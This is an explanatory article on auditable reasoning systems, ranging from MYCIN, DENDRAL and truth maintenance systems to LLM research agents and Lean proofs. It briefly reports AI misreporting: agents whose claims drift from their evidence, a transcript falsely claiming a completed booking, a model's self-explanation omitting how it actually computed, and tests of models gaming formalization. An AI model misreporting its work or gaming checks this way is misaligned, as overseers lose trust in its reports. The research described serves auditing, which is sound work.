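# Auditable reasoning systems for science and medicine: how machines can record evidence, inference and changes of belief

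## What makes a machine's conclusion auditable?

An auditable reasoning system is a computer program that records enough about how it reached each conclusion for someone else to trace, check and dispute the reasoning. Programmers have built such systems since the 1970s, when the medical program MYCIN could list the rules behind its advice on treating infections. The newest are research agents built around language models, which read papers, write code, run experiments and draft their own conclusions. Others include proof checkers, programs that withdraw a belief when the reasons for it fail, methods that attach a probability to each claim, and systems that map the arguments for and against a claim. Although their mechanisms differ, an auditor of any of them wants to know what a conclusion rests on and whether it would still hold if part of that support failed.

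### Evidence, inference and belief

Evidence here means a recorded observation, result or source passage that someone offers for or against a claim, such as a blood test result or a sentence in a journal article. An item's provenance is the record of where it came from and what anyone has done to it since. Auditors need provenance because two items that look separate can have the same origin.

An inference step applies a rule to some premises and yields a new claim. *Knowledge-Centric AI for Scientific Discovery* (Gomes, 2026) defines reasoning as deriving new conclusions from existing knowledge. Types of inference differ greatly in how certain their conclusions are. *Critique of impure reason* (Sim and Chen, 2025), a review of medical language models, illustrates this with a patient who has raised pressure in the skull, blurred vision and nausea. Abduction, which looks for the likeliest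 explanation, suggests a brain aneurysm or a stroke. A scan then shows no bleeding or swelling, so the aneurysm is ruled out by deduction, which is supposed to be certain. Induction, which generalises from cases already seen, makes a stroke probable.

The deduction in that example shows why the record should include the rule as well as the premises. The deduction is valid only if we assume that an aneurysm always shows up as bleeding or swelling. An unruptured aneurysm may show neither, and a neurologist who saw the assumption in the record could object to it. The premises and the rule together make up the claim's justification.

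A belief is a claim that the system holds. Some systems either accept a claim or leave it out, while others hold it to a degree between 0 and 1. Belief revision, in the broad sense, means changing what the system holds, or how strongly, when new evidence arrives or old evidence is discredited. Logicians define the term more strictly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) treats a state of belief as a set of sentences and distinguishes three operations on it. Expansion adds a sentence and removes nothing. Contraction removes a sentence. Revision adds a sentence and removes others where necessary to keep the set consistent.

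In one of the encyclopedia's examples, someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, but stops believing she had any children when a knowledgeable friend says the book is a historical novel. A reliable source then reports that Cleopatra did have a child. The reader should accept this without going back to believing that she had both a son and a daughter. A program can do this more easily if it has stored which beliefs came from the novel.

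### What an auditor does with a record

An auditor traces a conclusion back to its sources and checks whether each source and step provides the support the system claims. An auditor who disagrees needs to be able to dispute one premise or rule without disputing the rest. After a change, such as the loss of a source, the auditor reruns the reasoning to see which conclusions still hold.

*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how well claims can be traced and checked. It sorts the claims of several automated research systems into supported, drifted and unverifiable. A claim has drifted when it no longer matches the evidence cited for it. For example, an agent might propose adding to an existing model but replace the model while coding, so the score it reports belongs to a different comparison. A claim is unverifiable when the records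 are not enough to decide either way. For a fixed amount of auditing effort, Wang, Li and colleagues take a smaller share of unverifiable claims to mean greater auditability.

Missing records and false claims are separate findings. In one task, an audit checked 16 claims by the InternAgent-1.5 system that the code it ran matched the method it described. The auditors could not verify any of them, but they also confirmed no mismatch, so all 16 may have been true. The audit's measure leaves out replay, since a claim can have good support on file in a form that nobody can rerun.

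In *TRACE*, Chang and Chang (2026) propose a fixed set of fields for each record, including the claim, the kind of reasoning it calls for, the evidence, the warrant (the principle that licenses the move from evidence to claim), the tests and their failures, what is still missing, and a verdict. Their system may not save a memory or approve a plan until a record with a verdict exists. They compare the record to a flight recorder, which crash investigators depend on, and to a write-ahead log, the list of changes that a database writes down before making them. They state that the record does not make the underlying model more correct. They offer a specification with worked illustrations and leave measurement of its benefits to later work.

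### Language models, agents and harnesses

A language model is a neural network trained on text to produce text, including answers, plans and code. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a model by itself answers one prompt and stops, with no memory between calls. Its answer can draw on the documents in the prompt or on what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022) points out that a user cannot tell which of these the model used without a trace of its reasoning. For example, an answer about a drug trial can read much the same whether the model based it on the attached paper or on a half-relevant article from its training data.

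An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. The model outputs a request for a search or a calculation, software carries it out and adds the result to the prompt, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. An early error can affect every later step. The loop also makes replay harder, because a model's output varies from run to run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* shows that an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time. Running an agent again is therefore a new trial, and an auditor needs the stored outputs of the original run to replay it.

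The harness is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and rules. Some papers call it a scaffold, and Hugging Face sums up common usage as "Agent = Model + Harness". Tool calls pass through the harness, so it is the natural place to keep a log, and what an auditor can later see depends heavily on what the harness's programmers chose to save. Two products built on the same model can behave quite differently because their harnesses differ, so a record that names only the model omits part of the system that produced the conclusion.

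### Three kinds of record

Sometimes the recorded steps themselves produce the conclusion. The clearest case is a proof in Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel checks the proof, and the theorem counts as proved only if the kernel accepts it. Other tools can recheck the stored proof later. Removing a necessary step leaves the theorem unproved. In an ordinary calculation, too, the written steps determine the result.

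Other records are kept alongside the work, such as an agent's log, or transcript, which lists its outputs, tool calls and intermediate results. If the harness writes the log automatically, it can be excellent evidence of which searches the agent ran and in what order. But the conclusion does not depend on it, and would be the same if someone deleted a line or forgot to record one. Statements in a log can also be false. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that says at the end of its transcript that it has booked the flight, which has to be checked by looking for a reservation in the airline's database.

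The last kind of record is an explanation the machine gives after reaching its conclusion. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older language model, added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, its explanation described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying, and left out the lookup. Because the school method is a valid way to add, a reader who checked the explanation line by line would have found no errors, but would have learned little about how the model had worked.

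Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the output. By that standard, only a proof or calculation that produces the conclusion is faithful by construction, because the record is itself the cause. A log may be faithful if the software that keeps it is thorough. An account written afterwards may also be faithful, but its plausibility is poor evidence that it is. *Moxia* (2026) argues that a language model's shown work and its answer come from the same generative process, and that the work can be fluent while having nothing to do with the answer. Chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before or with its answer, is hard to place in any of these categories because it may or may not have produced the answer.

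*Moxia* describes a mathematical system designed so that its explanations match the steps it performed. A separate routine solves each type of question and outputs the answer with an ordered list of the transformations it used. The part that displays the explanation has no access to the question and can show only what is on the list. This guarantee does not cover how the question is interpreted. In one counting problem, a language model reads the question and passes the values n=7 and k=3 to the routine, which does all the mathematics. If the model had misread the question, the list would still accurately record the routine's steps, but the routine could have solved the wrong problem.

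*Language Models with Rationality* (2023) reports the same limit for a different design. A language model supplies statements and the links between them, a solver picks out a consistent set, and the system answers from that set. The resulting graph is a faithful explanation of the whole system's answer, but the paper does not claim that it shows how the language model reasons internally. Most practical systems also combine a language model with other components. An agent may call a calculator, its harness may log the call, and the model may then write a summary, so an auditor has to know whether they are reading the log or the summary.

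### Auditable does not mean correct

A proof can pass every check and still prove the wrong statement. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, warns that Lean can establish that a statement has been proved, but not that it is the intended statement. In November 2025 an AI tool called Aristotle found a solution to problem 124 on a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and wrote it out in Lean. The mathematician Thomas Bloom confirmed in a discussion kept in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) that the proof was correct. But according to a passage quoted on Hacker News, Erdős had stated the problem in three papers and left out a key hypothesis in two of them, which made the problem an easy consequence of a known result. Someone had to compare the statement with what Erdős meant to find the omission, because rechecking the proof would not have revealed it.

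*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) tested whether language models exploit this gap by translating a hard problem into an easy one and proving that instead. It found no systematic exploitation by two models on 303 logic problems when a model wrote the translation and the proof together. Separating the two jobs changed where unfaithful translations occurred but did not eliminate them, and current detection methods still miss some kinds.

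The checker can be wrong as well. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about sequences of whole numbers. He had produced it with AI assistance, and it exploited a fault in the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs. According to a postmortem by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, excerpted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan cut the proof down to a small contradiction, and the developers pushed a fix an hour after the report. Until then a malicious program could get the kernel to accept any theorem, even under the strictest recommended check, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). A second, independently written checker did not share the fault, but it had an unrelated bug, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. The episode still supports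 auditable records in one respect, because the false proof was public and other people found the fault by taking it apart.

Outside mathematics, a more common error is to reason correctly from a false premise. If a trial's data are fabricated, even a valid, well-documented derivation from them gives no reason to believe its conclusion.

### Why science and medicine ask for reasons

An accuracy score summarises performance on past cases, but scientists often have few cases and want conclusions that hold beyond them. Gomes gives the example of Newton's laws, which were based on experiments and observations on Earth but also held for the planets. High-quality experimental data are slow and costly to collect, so a scientific system must also rely on existing principles. People need to see which principles it used before they can judge whether its conclusion will hold under new conditions. Gomes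 therefore calls for systems that represent knowledge in ways that allow explanation and verification as well as prediction.

In medicine, Sim and Chen distinguish tests that mark only the final answer from tests that examine the rationale. Marking answers to exam-style questions is quick and easy to reproduce but offers only a high-level view. Examining the rationale usually takes expert readers, but it matters because a model can be right for a reason that will not last, such as a chance correlation in its training data. It matters more if the rationale is unreliable, and Barez and colleagues found that 14 of the 35 medical AI papers in their sample relied on chain of thought as an explanation of the model.

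A diagnostic program's average accuracy doesn't show whether it is wrong about a particular patient, or which conclusions to withdraw when a source turns out to be bad. A strong enough record might still justify using the program. Doctors already prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials show that they work. This argument is strongest when new patients resemble the ones in the test.

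### A trial reported twice and then retracted

A small invented example can show how each formal method handles that last difficulty. Hypothesis H is that drug D slows disease X. Before any trial, the system gives H a probability of 0.2, its prior. A trial report then favours H with a likelihood ratio of 4, meaning that results like these are four times as probable if H is true as if it is false. The posterior is the probability the system gives H after taking the report into account.

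Next, a second paper describes the same trial under a different title and first author, with the same patients and no new data. Finally, the trial is retracted, so its data can no longer be relied on, though nothing has shown that the drug fails. The second paper remains in the literature with no notice attached.

| Point in the case | What a good system has to settle |
|---|---|
| Before the trial | What the prior of 0.2 rests on, and whether anyone can inspect it |
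| After the first paper | How far belief in H should rise, and whether that is enough to accept H outright |
| After the second paper | Whether a second report of one trial should move belief at all |
| After the retraction | What to withdraw, and where belief in H should then stand |

A system that counts papers will treat the second paper as new support for H when it arrives, and may keep doing so after the first is retracted, because the second has not been. To avoid both mistakes, the system must record which trial each paper is based on. By the time of the retraction, it may also have drawn further conclusions from H, such as a recommendation to fund a larger trial, and it has to find those too.

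## How did the first expert systems show their reasoning, and where did they fall short?

Expert systems are programs that reason from a specialist's knowledge. Researchers at Stanford University built two of the first, DENDRAL for chemistry and MYCIN for medicine. In the foreword to a 1984 book on MYCIN, the computer scientist Allen Newell called it the "granddaddy" of expert systems, but added that its makers preferred to give DENDRAL the credit. People wrote the knowledge into both programs by hand, but only MYCIN let users question the result.

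### DENDRAL: propose a molecule, then test it

DENDRAL worked out the structure of organic molecules. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Computers, Artificial Intelligence, and Expert Systems in Biomedical Research*, it grew out of Joshua Lederberg's work for NASA's Mars missions. Lederberg had designed a computer-controlled mass spectrometer to look for signs of life, and in 1965 he applied the same principles to laboratory chemistry. A mass spectrometer fires electrons at a compound and breaks its molecules into charged fragments. The mass spectrum charts the fragments' masses and how common each one is.

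A chemist gave the program a compound's formula and mass spectrum. Buchs and colleagues list five routines in the original version. The first checked which classes of compound the spectrum suggested or ruled out. The second generated the structures that fitted the formula, those findings and the program's theory of chemical stability, as Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum explain in *HEURISTIC DENDRAL*. The third predicted each candidate's spectrum. The fourth rejected candidates whose predicted spectra conflicted with the real one, and the fifth scored the rest.

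For example, the formula C₂H₆O fits both ethanol and dimethyl ether. Ethanol tends to break between its two carbon atoms, which gives a strong peak at mass 31. Dimethyl ether has no bond between its carbons, and its strongest peak is at 45. A spectrum dominated by a peak at 31 would therefore be evidence against dimethyl ether.

This loop should suit an auditor, because each candidate's failure in the test can be traced to a specific wrong prediction. The first step needs more care, because if the program wrongly rules out a class of compound there, the correct molecule never reaches the test.

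In practice, chemists could see little of DENDRAL's reasoning. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of Buchanan and Shortliffe's *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (1984), compares DENDRAL to a hired gun, since users specified the target and accepted the results. The prediction routine could show where each predicted peak came from, but only for debugging. *DENDRAL* (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1993) calls the program the first expert system for scientific hypothesis formation. The program tested its hypotheses only against data a chemist supplied, whereas the robot scientists of later decades also ran their own experiments.

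### MYCIN: rules that a doctor could question

Work on MYCIN began in 1972. The program advised doctors on blood infections and later on meningitis, often before a laboratory had identified the organism responsible. Its designers planned from the start for it to explain its advice, because they assumed that doctors would not take advice from a program they could not examine.

MYCIN's knowledge consisted of about 450 if-then rules and about 1,000 further facts in tables. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, prints several of the rules. Rule 037 applies to an organism that is gram-negative (it does not hold a standard laboratory stain), rod-shaped, and able to live with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the rule gives "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family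 of bacteria that includes *E. coli*, and weak evidence (0.1) that it is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

MYCIN applied its rules by backward chaining, starting from the question it had to answer and working back to the facts it needed. In the consultation that Scott and colleagues reproduce, the goal is to identify an organism, and MYCIN looks up the rules that can help identify it. One of them, Rule 003, requires the organism's category, so finding the category becomes a new goal. Rule 037 can supply it. The program already has the stain, the shape and the oxygen requirement, but it has no rule for establishing where the patient caught the infection, so it asks the doctor.

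At this point the doctor can type WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the category, and prints Rule 037, listing the conditions already established separately from the one still open. A second WHY moves one step up the chain and prints Rule 003, which uses the category. HOW goes in the other direction. When the doctor asks how MYCIN established the oxygen requirement, it cites Rule 027, which gave 0.8 for an organism that can live with or without oxygen and 0.2 for one that lives only without it. When asked about the stain, MYCIN replies that the doctor supplied that fact in answer to question 11.

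These replies come from the history tree, a record that the program builds as it runs. It stores each goal, the rules MYCIN tried for it, whether each rule succeeded and why any failed. Programmers wrote the rules from a library of 60 basic components, each with a template for turning it into English, so the doctor reads a translation of the rule that ran. By Barez and colleagues' standard, that makes the explanation faithful to the program's steps. However, the programmers at first wrote the part that chose drugs as ordinary code, and the explanation program could not justify a specific prescription in the way it justified a diagnosis.

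### Certainty factors and the trial counted twice

The 0.8 in Rule 037 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how much a piece of evidence should lower or raise belief in a conclusion. Medical experts chose these numbers using their own judgement. The team had first considered using ordinary probability, but that would have required more numbers than the experts could provide.

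When two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors *a* and *b*, MYCIN combines them into

*a* + *b*(1 − *a*)

The first piece of evidence leaves a gap of 1 − *a* below certainty, and the second closes a fraction *b* of that gap. The combined certainty is *a* + *b* − *ab*, whichever piece of evidence comes first.

In the invented drug trial, suppose an expert assigns a favourable report a certainty factor of 0.6 for hypothesis H, that drug D slows disease X. The first paper brings the total for H to 0.6, and the second raises it to 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.84. The total should have stayed at 0.6, because both papers describe the same patients. After the retraction, someone could delete the first paper and rerun the program, but the second would still contribute 0.6 when the trial should now contribute nothing. The calculation does not use the prior of 0.2, because a certainty factor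 measures only a change in belief.

The HOW command would help only a little here. It would list two rules, one for each paper, so a doctor could see that the program had counted both. But the list would not show that the papers drew on the same trial unless someone had recorded this.

David Heckerman showed in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1986) that the formula assumes the pieces of evidence are independent of each other, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. In the drug case, once we know whether the drug works, the first paper should not help us predict what the second will report, but in fact it lets us predict the whole result.

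Heckerman's later article *The Certainty-Factor Model* makes the link to probability explicit. If λ is the likelihood ratio of a piece of favourable evidence, its certainty factor can be read as (λ − 1)/λ. A factor of 0.6 then corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2.5. Two independent reports of that strength would multiply to 6.25, which converts back to 0.84, exactly the figure that MYCIN's formula gives. The formula is therefore sound for two separate trials and wrong for one trial reported twice. (The running case's likelihood ratio of 4 would convert to 0.75, and counting it twice would give about 0.94.)

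Heckerman borrows a similar example from Max Henrion. Radio, television and newspaper reports all say that the Chernobyl disaster has killed thousands of people, and a person's belief in the claim rises with each report. The person should become less confident on learning that all the reports came from one source, but the certainty-factor model gives the same total whether the sources are shared or independent.

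Apart from double counting, MYCIN's rules have the problem that the right factor can depend on what else the program knows. Heckerman and Horvitz, in *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty*, describe three jars, one with a black and a white jelly bean, one with two white beans and one with two black. Someone picks a jar at random and draws beans from it, putting each one back. A black bean on the first draw doesn't change the chance that this is the mixed jar, but a black bean drawn after a white one proves that it is. A rule that infers "mixed jar" from "black bean" would need a factor of 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, and MYCIN allows only one factor per rule. An auditor therefore cannot tell whether the factor is right by reading the rule alone.

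MYCIN's designers knew about the overlap and had partly chosen it, because patients' records are often incomplete and they wanted several routes to the same conclusion. *Major Lessons from This Work* acknowledges that when all the data were present, nothing inside the program stopped it from using related evidence several times. The rule authors had to prevent this themselves, for instance by putting related findings into a single rule. For the drug trial, a rule with the condition "if either paper reports a benefit" would give 0.6 whether one or both papers had appeared, but its author would need to know beforehand that both papers described the same trial.

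The designers also argued that MYCIN did not need precise numbers, because it only had to separate likely organisms from unlikely ones, and the experts needed only four or five levels of strength to do so. This defence is reasonable for a small set of rules that a few people maintain, but much weaker for a program that reads the scientific literature, where nobody has checked in advance which papers use the same data.

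Certainty factors also measured more than belief. Their designers came to see them as measures of importance, which combined how likely an organism was with how dangerous it would be to leave untreated. A doctor looking at a factor of 0.8 could not separate the two. *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, by Shortliffe, one of the model's inventors, and Heckerman, its leading critic, sets out the model's limits and recommends Bayesian networks, which explicitly represent how pieces of evidence depend on one another.

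### A blinded test, and why no ward used the program

MYCIN gave good advice, whatever the faults of its arithmetic. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, first published in 1979, compared its prescriptions with those of doctors. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases from the records of a county hospital. MYCIN, five Stanford infectious disease specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatments the patients had actually received made a tenth set of prescriptions.

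Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions. They did not know who had written each one, or that one of the prescribers was a computer. A prescription counted as acceptable if the specialist thought it equivalent to their own choice or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most evaluators, out of 10 | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
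|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists | 34 to 50 (mean 55.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN ranked first, but it was only two ratings ahead of the best specialist, and ten cases are too few to establish that it was better. It is safer to conclude that it prescribed about as well as the Stanford specialists. Its score of 65% should also be read in light of disagreement among the evaluators. In one case, four of them would have given penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, while the other four wanted a second drug and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable. The study did not test the explanations, so it gives no evidence on whether WHY and HOW could help a doctor catch a mistake.

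The designers had always meant to try MYCIN on hospital wards, but they never did, and they stopped developing its knowledge of infections in 1978. *Major Lessons from This Work* gives mostly practical reasons. A consultation required 50 or 60 typed answers, some of which were already stored on other computers in the same building. Doctors could not enter an important finding until the program reached the relevant question. MYCIN also ran only on the kind of machine found in computer science laboratories, and the team did not want to rewrite it for smaller ones. Doctors at a teaching hospital could telephone specialists, so they saw little need for MYCIN's help. The medical side of the project also lost its funding after three years.

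A survey persuaded MYCIN's designers that doctors would not accept a program without explanations, partly because a doctor who prescribes without understanding the alternatives may be legally negligent. MYCIN had explanations and did well in a blinded test, but that was not enough for doctors to accept it. The designers later said they had been naive to believe that a good program would spread by itself.

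### What the rules left out

The most serious criticism of MYCIN's explanations came from William Clancey, a member of the project. He tried to use its rules to teach medical students, through a tutoring program called GUIDON, and found that the rules were not enough to teach from. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 article, gives the example of a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. MYCIN could print this rule and show that it had applied it, but it could not give the reason, which is that the drug binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth.

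The missing reason matters when a case is unusual. A doctor who knows that the danger is stained teeth can weigh it against a life-threatening infection that no other drug will treat, while someone who has only the rule has no basis for deciding when to break it. MYCIN's rule linking steroid treatment to meningitis caused by *E. coli* and similar bacteria also left out the reason, which is that steroids weaken the immune system and let bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body cause an infection.

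All the rules also had the same form, whether they stated a definition, a statistical pattern or a specialist's rule of thumb. The trace did not distinguish between them, even though a local pattern of infection may change within a year and a definition should still hold after a new clinical study. MYCIN could not explain its strategy either, such as why it considered alcoholism before steroids. Often the order depended only on which rule had been entered first.

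Clancey thinks the experts mostly did not leave out reasoning that they had used. When he asked physicians to justify rules they followed, they were often slow and tentative, or could not do it at all. Experienced doctors go straight from the finding to the conclusion because the steps between seldom change. It is also hard to decide how many of those steps to add, since a full account of the tetracycline rule soon gets into the chemistry of bonding. Clancey's answer was to connect each rule to a general process the reader already understands. He wrote a program that restated 40 meningitis rules as stages of an infection, such as how the organism enters the body and why the patient's defences fail to stop it.

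Clancey later became more cautious about what such explanations achieve. In the 1970s, the team saw a rule's justification as objective documentation of why the rule was correct. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) instead calls it a rationale written after the fact, which helps later readers interpret and improve the rule but does not prove it right. A faithful trace can therefore show exactly which rule produced a conclusion without establishing whether the rule should be believed.

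### The cost of writing knowledge by hand

MYCIN covered only a few kinds of infection, whereas INTERNIST-1, built at the University of Pittsburgh, was meant to cover all of internal medicine and had profiles of more than 500 diseases. Each profile listed the findings associated with a disease and scored how strongly each finding suggested the disease and how often patients with the disease had it. Randolph Miller, Harry Pople and Jack Myers evaluated the program in 1982 on 19 published hospital cases. It did about as well as the hospital's clinicians but worse than the experts who had discussed the cases in print. Miller and his colleagues judged it too unreliable for clinical use and listed its inability to explain its reasoning among its faults.

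Both programs depended on people to write down what specialists knew, which was slow. *Major Lessons from This Work* calls knowledge acquisition "the critical bottleneck in building expert systems". Specialists could rarely state good rules in the abstract, so the usual method was to run the program on a real case, show the specialist a wrong conclusion and work back to the faulty rule, with a programmer there to translate. The team considered having a program read journal articles, but they expected that simplifying the text for it first would take as much thought as writing the rules directly. They had no tool for reconciling specialists who described a problem in different terms, so they put one person in charge of keeping the rules consistent.

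The rules were also harder to maintain than their separate if-then form suggests. MYCIN ignored any condition whose total support did not exceed 0.2, a cut-off its designers added to avoid pointless questions. Some rule writers then chose their certainty factors with the cut-off in mind. For example, two rules at 0.1 each combine to 0.19, which is too little for MYCIN to consider an organism further without more support. Changing the cut-off later would therefore have changed the effect of those rules, even if nobody edited them.

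The MYCIN team recorded an author, date, written justification and literature references for each rule. But the program stored these notes as plain text and never used them in its reasoning. If a journal had retracted the study behind a rule, MYCIN would have kept applying the rule until someone searched the notes, found it and worked out by hand what else depended on it.

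## How can a program record the reasons for a belief and withdraw it later?

If a study was discredited, MYCIN's programmers would have had to search their notes by hand to find out what depended on it. In the late 1970s Jon Doyle, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, designed a program that could do this search itself. It stores the reasons for each belief in a form it can process, so when a reason fails, it can find every belief that depended on it.

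### Why ordinary logic cannot take a conclusion back

In classical logic, a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. If a sentence φ follows from a set of premises Γ, it also follows from Γ with any other sentence ψ added:

if Γ ⊢ φ, then Γ ∪ {ψ} ⊢ φ

Logicians call this property monotonicity. It suits mathematics, where a theorem stays proved as others are added, but it causes trouble in the invented drug trial. Suppose a program starts from "a paper reports that drug D slowed disease X" and "if a paper reports this, it is true", and derives hypothesis H, that D slows X. If we add the premise "the journal has retracted the paper", H is still derivable. If we add "H is false", H is still derivable and the premises now contradict each other, so classical logic allows any sentence to be proved from them.

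If a programmer wrote the exception into the rule, so that it applied only to papers that nobody had retracted, the program would need proof that a paper had not been retracted before it could apply the rule. It would need similar proofs about fraud, mislabelled samples and every other way a trial can go wrong. People usually assume that these things have not happened until they hear otherwise. A program that reasons this way needs a non-monotonic method, in which new information can remove a conclusion.

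### Doyle's truth maintenance system

Doyle's *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* describes a truth maintenance system as a way to record the justifications for a program's beliefs and update those beliefs. Doyle published the best-known account of the design in 1979. A second program, the problem solver, draws the inferences and passes each one to the truth maintenance system to be recorded. The truth maintenance system treats the statements as symbols, without interpreting them, and its only task is to work out which ones currently have support.

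Each statement has a node, which is labelled "in" if the program believes the statement and "out" if it does not. A justification for a node consists of two lists of other nodes, an in-list and an out-list. The justification is valid when every node on the in-list is in and every node on the out-list is out. A node is in if it has at least one valid justification. The out-list makes the system non-monotonic, because a belief can depend on the absence of another belief.

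The drug trial needs only a few nodes:

| Node | In-list | Out-list |
|---|---|---|
| U: the trial's data are unsound | (no justification yet) | |
| S: the trial's data are sound | empty | U |
| H: drug D slows disease X | first paper, S | empty |
| H, by a second justification | second paper, S | empty |
| F: someone should fund a larger trial | H | empty |

At first U is out, so S is in by default, and H and F are also in. The retraction notice then gives the program a justification for U. U comes in, so S goes out. Both justifications for H then fail, so H goes out, and so does the recommendation F. The program keeps the failed justifications, so if the journal later reinstated the trial, S, H and F would come back in without any new inference.

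"Out" means only that the program has no working reason to believe a statement. The statement "D does not slow X" would have its own node, which would also be out in this case. That is correct because the retraction did not show that the drug fails.

Doyle's system also bans circular support. For example, the program might infer from H that specialists will recommend the drug, and also treat specialists' recommendations as a reason to believe H. After the retraction, it could keep both beliefs because each supports the other. The ban prevents this by requiring every chain of support to end outside the loop.

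### Tracing a contradiction to an assumption

Suppose that, before any retraction, a laboratory test indicates that patients do not absorb the drug. The program accepts by default that the test is reliable (call this A) and infers that D does not slow X. H and its denial are now both in, so the problem solver marks the pair as a contradiction.

The truth maintenance system follows the justifications back from the contradiction until it reaches beliefs that it holds only because something else is out, in this case S and A. It picks one to withdraw, say S, and adds a new justification for U, the node on S's out-list. The new justification has A on its in-list and means "if the absorption test is reliable, the trial's data are unsound". U comes in, so S and H go out and the contradiction disappears. If someone later finds a fault in the absorption test, A goes out, the new justification for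 U fails, and S and H come back in.

This technique, dependency-directed backtracking, also saves work. De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, gives a puzzle with three variables, each of which can be 0 or 1 and feeds into a lengthy calculation. Trying all eight combinations takes 24 calculations. A program that abandons a combination as soon as it fails and changes its most recent choice needs 14. Eight of those are repeats or follow a choice that had nothing to do with the failure, so a program with dependency records can do it in six.

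The records narrow the error to S or A but do not show which is wrong. An auditor would therefore want to know how the program chose between them.

### Storing the assumptions behind each belief

Doyle's system keeps one consistent set of beliefs at a time, so it cannot easily compare the case where the trial is sound with the case where the absorption test is reliable, or return to one after leaving it. Johan de Kleer needed to make such comparisons to find faults in electronic circuits. His program assumed that each component worked, predicted the circuit's behaviour and used any contradiction to narrow down which components might have failed. To do this, it had to hold several incompatible sets of assumptions in memory at once.

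De Kleer's assumption-based system gives each belief a label, which lists the sets of assumptions, called environments, from which the belief follows. He calls a set that leads to a contradiction a nogood, and the program removes it from every label. Labels are also minimal, so if {A} supports a belief, the program doesn't list {A, B} as well. To find out whether a belief holds under certain assumptions, the program only has to check whether those assumptions include all of an environment in the belief's label.

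One of de Kleer's examples shows how the program computes a label. The equation x + y = 1 holds under {A, B} or {B, C, D}, and x = 1 holds under {A, C} or {D, E}. The program already knows that {A, B, E} is a nogood. Together the equations give y = 0, so the program merges each environment of the first with each environment of the second:

- {A, B} and {A, C} give {A, B, C}, which it keeps.
- {A, B} and {D, E} give {A, B, D, E}, which it drops because it contains the nogood.
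- {B, C, D} and {A, C} give {A, B, C, D}, which it drops because {A, B, C} is already enough.
- {B, C, D} and {D, E} give {B, C, D, E}, which it keeps.

In the drug trial example, the first paper supports H on the assumption S, that the trial's data are sound, so the label of H is {{S}}. The second paper supports H on the same assumption, so the label stays {{S}}, whereas MYCIN's formula raised its total from 0.6 to 0.84 when the second paper was added. After the retraction, the program stops assuming S, and H loses the support of both papers at once. If the recommendation to fund a larger trial also assumed that money was available (M), its label would be {{S, M}}, so it would lose its support too. If a separate trial had supported H on its own assumption S₂, the label of H would have been {{S}, {S₂}}, and H would still have had support after the retraction.

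The result depends on someone having recorded that both papers describe the same trial. If the person entering the second paper had given it a new assumption, the program would have treated it as a separate trial and kept H after the retraction. The label also doesn't show how strongly to believe H. H is "in" whether one sound trial supports it or two, and the prior of 0.2 doesn't affect the label, so a system that needs degrees of belief has to use probability as well.

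Each assumption is either in an environment or not, so *n* assumptions allow 2ⁿ environments. Five assumptions allow 32, and a thousand allow a number with 302 digits. De Kleer nevertheless considered a thousand assumptions practical, because the program never lists most of the sets. A belief that follows from {S} also follows from every larger consistent set that includes S, so one short entry covers them all. Similarly, with five assumptions, the nogood {A, B, E} rules out four sets in one step.

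This does not always keep labels small. If a conclusion needs 20 premises and each premise has two separate supports, its label can need 2²⁰ environments (more than a million), none of them redundant.

### Which belief should go?

Neither system has a principled way to choose which belief to withdraw when beliefs conflict. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a theory of the conditions that such a choice should meet to be rational. Logicians call the theory AGM, from the initials of the three surnames.

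Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, adapt an example that shows why the choice is hard. Someone believes three sentences:

1. John was born in Portugal.
2. Pedro was born in Massaguassú.
3. John and Pedro are compatriots.

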